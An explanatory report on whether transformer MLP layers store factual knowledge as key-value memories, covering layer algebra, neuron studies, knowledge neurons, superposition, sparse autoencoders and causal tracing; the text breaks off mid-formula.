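# Do transformer MLP up-projections store facts, and what does that imply for the rank of the layer's computation?

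## How does an MLP layer work, and what would it mean for it to store a fact?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which are neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each transformer block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. Many papers call the MLP layer a "feed-forward layer" or "FFN".

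According to a widely repeated hypothesis, MLP layers store the model's factual knowledge like a key-value memory. One set of weights detects a subject, such as France, and another set produces what the model associates with it. Some versions place the facts specifically in the up-projection, the matrix that maps the layer's input into a wider space before another matrix maps it back down. The rank of a matrix is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can act. If a layer stores many thousands of facts, rank might limit how many, and it is not obvious whether mapping the input to a wider space and back increases the rank.

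### The layer, step by step

At each position the network carries a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned during training, and each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the final prediction as the embedding plus everything the layers added, converted by one last matrix into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

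For each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones. The weights depend on how well the positions match. Attention layers are the only part of the network that moves information between positions.

The MLP layer starts from the residual stream at a single position, usually after a normalisation step that rescales it; call this input x. The up-projection W_up, a matrix with m rows and d columns, turns x into m scores. Each score is the dot product of x with one row of the matrix, so it is large when x points the same way as that row. A nonlinearity σ then acts on each score separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The m numbers that result are the hidden activations, and the down-projection W_down, with d rows and m columns, maps them back to a vector of width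 d, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In one line:

y = W_down σ(W_up x)

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, with MLP layers that used d = 512, m = 2,048 and ReLU. The layers also had biases, which are constants added to each score before the nonlinearity and to each output. Not counting biases, each layer has 2 × 512 × 2,048 weights, or about 2.1 million.

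Most recent models use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single up-projection with two matrices of the same shape and multiplied their outputs element by element, after passing one of them through the nonlinearity:

y = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The names of the three matrices (gate, up-projection and down-projection) follow *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). The up-projection has a slightly different role in the two designs. In the older layer the nonlinearity acts on the up-projection's output, whereas in the gated layer it acts on the gate's output and the up-projection contributes a linear factor.

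A third matrix adds weights, so Shazeer kept the layer the same size by cutting the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in a model with d = 768. The gated layers predicted missing text better. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU, the variant whose σ is Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since become standard in open models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

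The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers with d = 4,096 and m = 14,336. Each gated MLP layer has 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 weights, about 176 million, and all 32 have about 5.6 billion. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives 8.03 billion parameters for the Llama 3.1 model with the same dimensions, so the MLP layers contain roughly 70 per cent of them. This is close to the two-thirds that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) reported for the older design in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. According to *LIMINAL* (2025), DeepSeek V3 replaces the single large MLP in most layers with a mixture of experts, a collection of smaller MLPs of which only a few run at any one position.

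### The layer as a lookup

Researchers call each of the m hidden coordinates a neuron. Neuron i has its own row of the up-projection, k_i, and its own column of the down-projection, v_i. A matrix times a vector is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, so the ungated layer is exactly the same thing as

y = Σ σ(k_i · x) v_i

with the sum running over all m neurons. Each neuron compares the input with k_i, and the better the match, the more of v_i the layer adds to the residual stream. This looks like a lookup table in which k_i is a key and v_i is the value stored under it, except that the match is a matter of degree and many entries can answer at once. In a gated layer the coefficient of v_i becomes σ(g_i · x)(u_i · x), where g_i and u_i are the neuron's rows in the gate and the up-projection. The key then has two halves. The coefficient can also be negative, in which case the layer subtracts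 the value.

The nonlinearity gives us a reason to study individual neurons. Without it, one could rotate the hidden space by any orthogonal matrix O and undo the rotation in the down-projection, since W_down O⁻¹ O W_up = W_down W_up. The layer would compute the same output with entirely different keys and values. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are therefore more likely to have a meaning of their own. The equation still doesn't require a neuron to represent only one thing.

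The comparison with a memory comes from earlier models that were built with memories. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) gave a network a set of sentences ("Sam drops the apple") and a question ("Where is the apple?"). The network took the inner product of the question's vector with each sentence's vector, then used a softmax to turn these scores into positive weights that sum to one. It returned the weighted sum of a second set of vectors, one for each sentence.

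Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, gave each memory entry a key, which the network matches against the question, and a separate value, which it returns. Entries included triples such as (Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott), with the subject and relation as the key and the object as the value. The network answered 93.9 per cent of questions about films correctly when using a hand-built database, compared with 78.5 per cent for a memory network without separate keys. They also had to store every triple in reverse, because a key containing the film does not help the network answer "What did Ridley Scott direct?".

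Vaswani and colleagues compared MLP layers to attention in an appendix titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters". An attention layer also compares a query with keys and sums values, but it computes its keys and values from the text. The appendix treats the MLP layer as attention whose keys and values are fixed weights, with ReLU in place of softmax. Vaswani and colleagues also replaced the MLP layers with attention over trained key-value pairs, keeping the number of parameters the same. Two configurations got translation scores of 25.5 and 25.9, compared with 25.8 for the original model.

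In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) replaced the MLP layers with trained key-value pairs in the attention layers. Their language models performed about as well as ordinary transformers.

These experiments show that a lookup over fixed pairs can do the MLP layer's job, but not what an ordinary MLP layer learns to put in its pairs. Geva and colleagues went on to ask that question. It is harder to answer for a transformer than for a memory network, whose designers know what each slot contains because they filled it, since training sets the transformer's keys and values and nobody labels them.

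Replacing softmax with ReLU also changes how the values are weighted. Softmax weights must sum to one, so raising one key's weight lowers the others, and an input that matches no key still returns a weighted average of all the values. With ReLU, each neuron responds independently, and the layer can add nothing if no key matches.

### A toy fact by hand

In this report, a fact is an association from a subject and a relation to an attribute, such as from France and "capital" to Paris. An invented example shows how one neuron might store a fact. The residual stream has three coordinates, which stand for "Michael", "Jordan" and "basketball", and the model is at the token "Jordan" in the name Michael Jordan. The MLP layer processes each position separately, so an earlier attention layer must already have copied to this position the information that the previous token was "Michael". The MLP layer's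 input is then x = (1, 1, 0).

The neuron has the key k = (1, 1, 0), a bias of −1.5, the value v = (0, 0, 2), and a ReLU nonlinearity.

| Input | k · x | With the bias | After ReLU | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael" and "Jordan" (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1) |
| "Michael" only (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| "Jordan" only (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

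When both names are present, the residual stream becomes (1, 1, 1), and later layers can use the "basketball" coordinate. The neuron adds nothing to the residual stream for a text about Michael Jackson or the river Jordan.

A linear layer could not do this, because its output for (1, 1, 0) is the sum of its outputs for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If each name alone adds nothing, the two together add nothing. The bias is also necessary, because without it a single name would give an output of 1 after the ReLU. Many recent models, including Llama, have no biases, but a gated layer can get the same result by multiplication. Let the gate's row be (1, 0, 0) and the up-projection's row be (0, 1, 0). With ReLU on the gate, the product is 1 when both names are present and 0 when either is missing. With Swish, as in SwiGLU, the product is about 0.73 when both are present and 0 when either is missing.

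The toy example gives each word its own coordinate, whereas real models use overlapping directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. A more important limitation is that the neuron's output doesn't depend on the relation. It adds "basketball" both after "Michael Jordan played" and after "Michael Jordan was born in", so by the definition above it holds only part of a fact. One remedy is to add a fourth coordinate for the relation "sport", with a 1 in that position in the key and a bias of −2.5. The key then combines subject and relation, as in Miller and colleagues' scheme. The other remedy is to let the neuron supply attributes of Michael Jordan regardless of the question and have a later part of the network select the relevant one.

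### Outer products, rank and singular values

A single key k with a single value v, and no nonlinearity, is the outer product of v and k, which is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i times k_j. For v = (1, 1) and k = (1, 1), both rows are (1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by any input x gives (k · x) v, which is a multiple of (1, 1). The matrix has rank one because all its outputs lie along one direction.

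The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every matrix has perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches them, here 3 and 1. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so A has rank two, while the outer product above, with singular values 2 and 0, has rank one. Rank counts a stretch of 0.001 the same as a stretch of 1, so some researchers prefer effective rank, which depends on the relative sizes of the singular values and is about 1.75 for A.

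A is also the sum of three outer products: (1, 1) with itself, (1, 0) with itself and (0, 1) with itself. Read as a memory, it holds three key-value pairs, although its rank is only two. The pairs interfere with one another. The key (1, 0) should return (1, 0), but A returns (2, 1) because the key also partly matches (1, 1). The number of pairs in a matrix and its rank are therefore different quantities. In a layer with d = 4,096 and m = 14,336 they must differ, because the up-projection has 14,336 rows but only 4,096 columns, so its rank cannot exceed 4,096.

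The same algebra applies to any MLP layer, trained or random, so being able to write a layer as a key-value lookup is no evidence that it stores facts. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) restates a result known since the 1960s, that any linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its initial weights plus a sum of outer products, one for each training example. The keys are the inputs the layer received in training, and the values are the corresponding error signals. By this reading, every weight matrix in the network is a key-value memory, including those in attention layers and W_up taken alone. The decomposition is also not unique, as A shows.

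### Three claims that often run together

"MLP layers store facts as key-value memories" can mean at least three things, and each could be true while the others are false.

The broadest claim is that facts are located in the MLP layers rather than in attention layers or embeddings. One can test this by disabling or replacing the output of the MLP layers at some position, checking whether the model still recalls that Paris is the capital of France, and comparing the result with the same intervention on attention. The MLP layers have most of the weights, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it. The claim also doesn't require a separate neuron for each fact, since a layer could hold every fact as a pattern across thousands of neurons.

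A narrower claim is that each neuron pairs a recognisable input pattern with a matching output, as in the toy example. Testing this means checking, for each neuron, whether the texts that activate it share a pattern and whether the tokens its value promotes fit that pattern. Even a perfect result would not show that the pairs are facts, because a neuron that responds to "in large" and promotes "part" is a good key-value pair but contains no knowledge about the world.

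The most specific claim is that the facts are stored in the up-projection rather than the down-projection. The toy neuron complicates this claim, because setting either its key or its value to zero makes the model lose the fact. The key represents Michael Jordan and the value represents basketball, and they are connected only by belonging to the same neuron. Deleting weights from one matrix therefore can't show which matrix stores the fact, and neither can evidence about the layer as a whole. Testing the claim requires an experiment that treats the matrices differently, such as freezing one at random values during training to see whether the model can still learn facts with the other, or changing an answer by editing only one matrix. In gated models, the experiment must also cover the gate.

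## What do single MLP neurons detect and write?

From 2020 to 2022, the first researchers to check individual neurons for matching keys and values used models that are very small by today's standards.

### The patterns behind the keys

Geva and colleagues studied a language model with 16 layers, d = 1,024 and m = 4,096, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They sampled ten neurons per layer, or 160 of the model's 65,536. For each one, they computed the activation on every prefix of every training sentence, where a prefix is the sentence cut off after some word. A graduate student in natural language processing then read the neuron's 25 prefixes with the highest activation and looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students labelled a pattern shallow if the prefixes shared wording, such as the last word, and semantic if they shared a topic.

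The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6, and 65 to 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted some pattern. A neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominated layers 10 to 16. A second test used 1,600 neurons and no annotators. Deleting the last word of a prefix changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

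Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's value vector by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-scoring token was the word that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5 per cent of neurons at its peak, whereas a random draw from the vocabulary would be right 0.0004 per cent of the time. A random draw is a weak baseline, because always guessing "the" would also beat it by a wide margin. The method may also underestimate agreement in the lower layers, because the output matrix is normally applied to the final residual stream, and earlier layers may use different directions for the same words.

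For some neurons, the word they promoted was usually the next word in the text that activated them. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", and that word followed 92 per cent of the 50 prefixes that activated the neuron most, as in "owing in large part". Among the 100 value vectors with the most confident predictions, 46 had a top prediction that matched the next word of at least one of their neuron's top 50 prefixes.

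A layer's output usually combines many neurons, however. On 4,000 prefixes from outside the training data, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active. In at least about 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token differed from that of every neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "of", or the prefix had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggested that single neurons may store complete patterns only when those patterns are very common.

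This is good evidence that keys respond to patterns, but weak evidence about facts. None of the published examples links a particular subject to an attribute. One neuron in layer 10 detects the relation "part of", but responds equally to an Indian delegation and to *Toy Story* in a list of films. A neuron in layer 5 responds to prefixes ending in "press", whether a player is about to press a button or a politician is talking to the press.

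The top 25 prefixes, out of roughly 100 million, also show only a neuron's strongest responses. If a typical input activates 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, then the average neuron is active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs. Texts about television make up a much smaller share of Wikipedia, so the top prefixes leave most of a neuron's activity unexplained.

### The words that values promote

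A follow-up, by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at values in more detail. Suppose a neuron has activation a and value v, and let e_w be the row of the output matrix for token w. Adding a·v to the residual stream multiplies the token's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, by

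exp(a e_w · v)

The product e_w · v is fixed, so each value ranks the vocabulary in the same order on every input. The activation sets how much weight that ranking gets.

Annotators examined the top 30 tokens for each of 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from the smallest GPT-2, looking for patterns shared by at least four tokens. One GPT-2 value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 per cent of the top tokens belonged to some concept, compared with 22.7 per cent for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 per cent, so well over half of its top tokens fitted no concept the annotators could find. When only meaningful categories were counted, the contrast in GPT-2 was sharper, at 24.9 per cent of tokens against 4 per cent for random vectors.

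Geva and colleagues also asked whether a word reaches the top of the ranking because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other words. They examined the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer. When a word rose to the top and stayed there, a few of these neurons had strongly raised its score. When a word lost the top position, the ten neurons had on average hardly lowered its score, so other words had overtaken it. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading word's score.

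They also showed that changing the values' activations affects what the model writes. They picked ten GPT-2 values that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank" and held their activations at a high level. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. However, a value that promotes names of drinks promotes a category of words, so it could contribute to many facts about drinks without containing any of them.

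### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues started from facts and looked for the neurons responsible. They gave BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their data covered 27,738 facts, each worded in several ways.

Their attribution method scores each neuron separately. Let a be the neuron's activation on the prompt and P(z) the probability of the right answer when one sets that activation to z and leaves everything else alone. The score is

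a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

which adds up the effect on the answer as the activation grows from zero to its actual value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. For each prompt they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one, and then only those that recurred across most wordings of the fact. This second step should remove neurons that respond to the wording.

The search found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, but this number largely reflects the researchers' choice of threshold, which they adjusted for each relation until the average lay between two and five. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be tied to a relation, such as "capital of", more than to a particular subject or object, such as Ireland or Dublin.

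Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. Both changes are relative, so a 29.03 per cent drop would lower a probability of 0.80 to about 0.57. Changing neurons that Dai and colleagues chose only for their high activation had almost no effect.

The suppression result follows partly from how the neurons were selected. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score above equals P(a) − P(0), which is the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron is silenced. The method therefore selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability. The doubling experiment is more informative because the score doesn't cover activations above a.

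In a further test on sentences from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when a sentence contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 when it contained only the subject. This suggests that the neurons respond to more than the name "Ireland". But Dai and colleagues blanked out random words in the subject-only sentences, so the model was predicting a different kind of word, which may explain some of the gap.

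### Knowledge or word patterns?

The most direct challenge came from Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), who ran the same search on grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* BERT had to choose between "this", "that", "these" and "those" in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". The search found the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". It found another for 93 per cent of the nouns paired with "this" and 75 per cent of the nouns paired with "that". Silencing the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had used neither word. The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons, and the search localised grammar about as narrowly as facts.

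The plural neuron doesn't follow the grammatical rule exactly. Silencing it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is correct with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plurals. The effect on BERT's choices was small too, as silencing the neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of the answers across four sets of grammatical tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the data.

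They then tested ROME, an editing method that rewrites MLP weights instead of switching neurons off. ROME installed the new answer in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, but the change was narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to the original prompt but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" that do not amount to knowledge.

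The grammar result is a convincing criticism of the search, which evidently finds neurons for anything that a few neurons influence. It doesn't show that facts are absent, because a layer could store both grammatical patterns and facts. Silencing two to five neurons has only a small effect, which counts against the idea that a handful of neurons holds a fact, but the effect would also be small if the layer spread each fact over many neurons.

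Whether ROME's failures show that the edited model lacks knowledge depends on what one means by knowledge. If knowing that Canada's capital is Rome requires knowing that Rome is the capital of Canada, the edited model lacks that knowledge. But if each direction is a separate fact, as in Miller and colleagues' memory network, the model can know one without the other. The toothache example is harder to explain away, since "tooth pain" should lead to the same entry if the key represents meaning. Even so, it only shows how an artificial edit generalises, and the original association may have a broader key than the edit's.

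### Superposition

The number of neurons also gives a more general reason to doubt that single neurons are the right units. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Knowledge Microscope* that the smallest Gemma 2 model has roughly 240,000 neurons but learned from about 2 trillion tokens, which probably contain many more facts than that. If the model knows more facts than it has neurons, neurons must each take part in several facts. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is about Ireland".

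For example, suppose four neurons, A to D, represent features in superposition, and each feature activates two of them. There are six pairs, so four neurons can represent six features. To check for feature AB, a later layer adds the activations of A and B. If only one feature is present, the sum is 2 for AB, 1 for a feature that shares one neuron with AB (such as AC), and 0 for CD, so a threshold of 1.5 detects AB correctly. The scheme fails when AB and CD occur together, because all four neurons are then active and all six features seem to be present. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as facts about different people and places.

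Larger layers have less interference. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, two features that each use ten random neurons share about 0.02 neurons on average, so their directions are almost orthogonal. With 100,000 such features, each neuron would take part in about 244 of them. Silencing one neuron would weaken each of those features by a tenth and might erase none. This would explain why suppressing knowledge neurons lowers the probability of an answer but seldom changes the top answer. It also means that the texts that activate a neuron most can look coherent even though the neuron contributes to many other features at lower activations.

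### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that combine many neurons, one can try to find those directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It turns an activation vector h into a longer list of features f and then rebuilds h from them:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), h′ = W_dec f + b_dec

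Training rewards the SAE for making h′ close to h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Researchers hope each entry will then represent one thing.

Chen and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons on factual recall in two Gemma 2 models. For each fact they removed either the most active features or the neurons that a knowledge-neuron search had selected. Removing features from the residual stream just after the MLP layer cut the probability of the right answer by about 85 per cent, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing the neurons. A single feature had about three times the effect of a single neuron. The features were also easier to interpret. Another language model's predictions of when each unit would be active correlated with the real activations at about 0.6 for features, four times the figure for neurons.

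The residual stream contains the output of attention and of all earlier layers, so a feature from it isn't purely a product of the MLP layer. But this can't explain the whole gap, because features from the MLP layer's own activations had nearly as large an effect. The removal procedure may also add to the effect, because it replaces the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and the reconstruction error may itself lower the answer's probability.

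Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of neurons in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared neurons and SAEs on five models using SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, and found close scores on most tests. In the auto-interpretation test, a language model summarises what a unit responds to, then uses the summary to predict whether the unit will be active on new text. The table gives results for layer 13 of the smallest Gemma 2 model. The last column shows how many of 50 units one of the researchers could interpret from ten example texts, without knowing where each unit came from.

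| Units | Auto-interpretation score | Share of the layer's output reproduced | Understandable to a person, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.710 | 1.00 | 14 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.16 | 18 |
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.70 | 15 |
| Neurons of a random, untrained network | 0.679 | 1.00 | not tested |

Neurons in the untrained network score 0.679, so trained neurons are only 0.031 above that baseline, while SAE features are 0.103 above it. In Llama 3.1 8B the margins are 0.095 and 0.161. Neurons are therefore "nearly as interpretable" as SAE features by raw score, but less so by improvement over the untrained network. Keeping only the ten most active neurons almost closes the gap with SAE features, but those ten reproduce just 16 per cent of the variation in the layer's output.

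Ye and colleagues, using human judgement, found no clear pattern in 36 of 50 neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues' annotators had earlier found a pattern for every neuron they examined. The studies used different models, but also different standards, since Geva and colleagues' annotators needed only three similar prefixes out of 25 to count a pattern. Under Ye and colleagues' stricter standard, SAE features were unclear about as often as neurons, in 35 of 50 cases.

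One SAEBench test comes close to testing for stored facts. It measures whether edits through neurons or SAE features can change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing another, such as its continent. Both kinds of edit left the other attribute unchanged at least 95 per cent of the time. But neither gave control over individual facts in this test, because edits through neurons changed the intended attribute only about 1 per cent of the time, and edits through SAE features only 0.2 per cent.

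It is also unclear whether the model uses the new features. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' values with the features of a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. Only 5.7 per cent of neurons closely matched a transcoder feature, and 66 per cent of the transcoder's features resembled no neuron. The transcoder may have separated features that the neurons hold in superposition, or produced features that the model doesn't use. Ye and colleagues say they cannot fully distinguish these explanations with their analysis.

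### Specialisation in stronger models

Neurons might be poor units in weak models and better ones in strong models. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, tested this on 20 open models with questions about 525 Wikipedia topics, mostly people, places and events. For each topic they found the neurons whose activations differed most between questions about the topic and unrelated questions. They silenced between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in every layer after the fifth and measured the accuracy that remained. The specialisation score is

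|G − C| / G₀

where C is the accuracy on the topic after silencing, G the accuracy on unrelated questions after silencing, and G₀ the accuracy before. A high score means that the model lost the topic and kept the rest.

Across the 20 models, the correlation between the score and accuracy was 0.92. Within the Qwen1.5 family, the score rose from 0.019 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.184 in the 14-billion-parameter model, while accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.82. Popular topics had higher scores than obscure ones. In OLMo 2 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, specialisation appeared late in training, after accuracy had begun to improve.

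Some of the correlation is automatic, because silencing neurons can't take much accuracy from a model that already answers at chance. This can't explain the Qwen result, though. With four answer options, chance is 0.25, so the highest possible score rises only from 0.59 to 0.70 between the smallest and largest model, while the actual score rises almost tenfold. A more serious weakness is that Hong and colleagues selected the neurons with the same ten questions they used for scoring, so the result might not extend to new questions about the same topic.

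Even the specialised models don't have a neuron for each fact. The difference between G and C peaked when Hong and colleagues silenced between 5 and 20 per cent of the neurons. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, 5 per cent is over 700. These groups also correspond to whole topics, such as all the model's information about one person, rather than single associations.

To test whether specialisation improves recall, Hong and colleagues further trained two 7-billion-parameter models on texts about ten topics. Updating only the values that were most active for those topics raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67 in Llama 2 and from 0.72 to 0.77 in Qwen2. Updating the same number of randomly chosen values gave 0.58 and 0.71, and updating all the values gave 0.63 and 0.73. The results rank in the same order in both models, but with only ten topics and reported spreads of 0.1 to 0.3, the differences are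 too small to establish that specialisation causes better recall.

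## Which parts of the network recall a fact?

Silencing a few neurons weakens a model's recall of a fact but seldom eliminates it, so several groups have studied larger parts of the network. They ask which layers a model needs to recall a fact, at which word of the prompt it needs them, and how much recall depends on attention. They usually disturb the network while it processes a prompt and measure how the probability of the right answer changes.

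### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing and the ROME editing method. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream at every position after every layer. Each of these saved vectors is a hidden state.
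2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so it usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace one hidden state with its saved value from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the researchers restore one state. The total effect is then 0.8, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.4.

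In GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring only the hidden state after layer 15 at the subject's last token ("Needle" in the example) recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. Hidden states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them.

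Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

They then restored a hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of it. The low layers therefore seem to contribute mainly by giving the middle MLP layers the right input. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

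The position also affects what these layers could store. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at "Needle" cannot depend on the later words "is in downtown". An MLP layer at that position therefore has to supply attributes of the Space Needle regardless of which relation follows, like the toy neuron that adds "basketball" for Michael Jordan whatever the relation. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers do this, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

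This is good evidence that MLP layers at a particular place in the network take part in recall. But tracing restores activations and leaves the weights unchanged. It can show that a hidden state carries information that leads to "Seattle", but not which weight matrix links the Space Needle to Seattle. The figures are also averages over 1,000 facts, and the network may recall individual facts through other parts.

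### From the subject to the answer

If the MLP layers supply many attributes, some other part of the network has to select the right one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) looks for that part in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model answered correctly.

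Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it at different layers shows where the final position receives information it needs from elsewhere. Geva and colleagues prevented the final position from attending to the subject over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which contains the relation, cut the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives the relation first and information about the subject afterwards.

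To see what the subject's position contains by then, they multiplied its hidden state by the output matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, whereas the average of the name's token embeddings gave 4.1 per cent in GPT-2. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

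The last step is extraction. Geva and colleagues checked whether the token an attention layer promoted most at the final position was the model's answer. This was true of at least one attention layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, and of at least one MLP layer for 31.3 per cent. When they blocked attention to the subject, the figure for attention layers fell to 30.2 per cent.

In this account, recalling that Paris is the capital of France takes three steps. Early MLP layers add attributes of France at the word "France", the relation "capital" reaches the final position, and attention heads there pick out Paris. (An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights.)

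The evidence for the first step is somewhat indirect. Words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about Iron Man are related to him, but the hidden state may not link each of them to a relation. When an attention layer extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position. A few very low ranks can distort such an average, but it suggests that the heads do more than copy the strongest attribute. In 30 to 39 per cent of extractions, depending on the model, a head's own weights mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so attention may also store part of the association.

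### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the extraction step more closely, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The method splits a token's score among the components of the network. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the score of a token t before the softmax is

score(t) = Σ e_t · o_c

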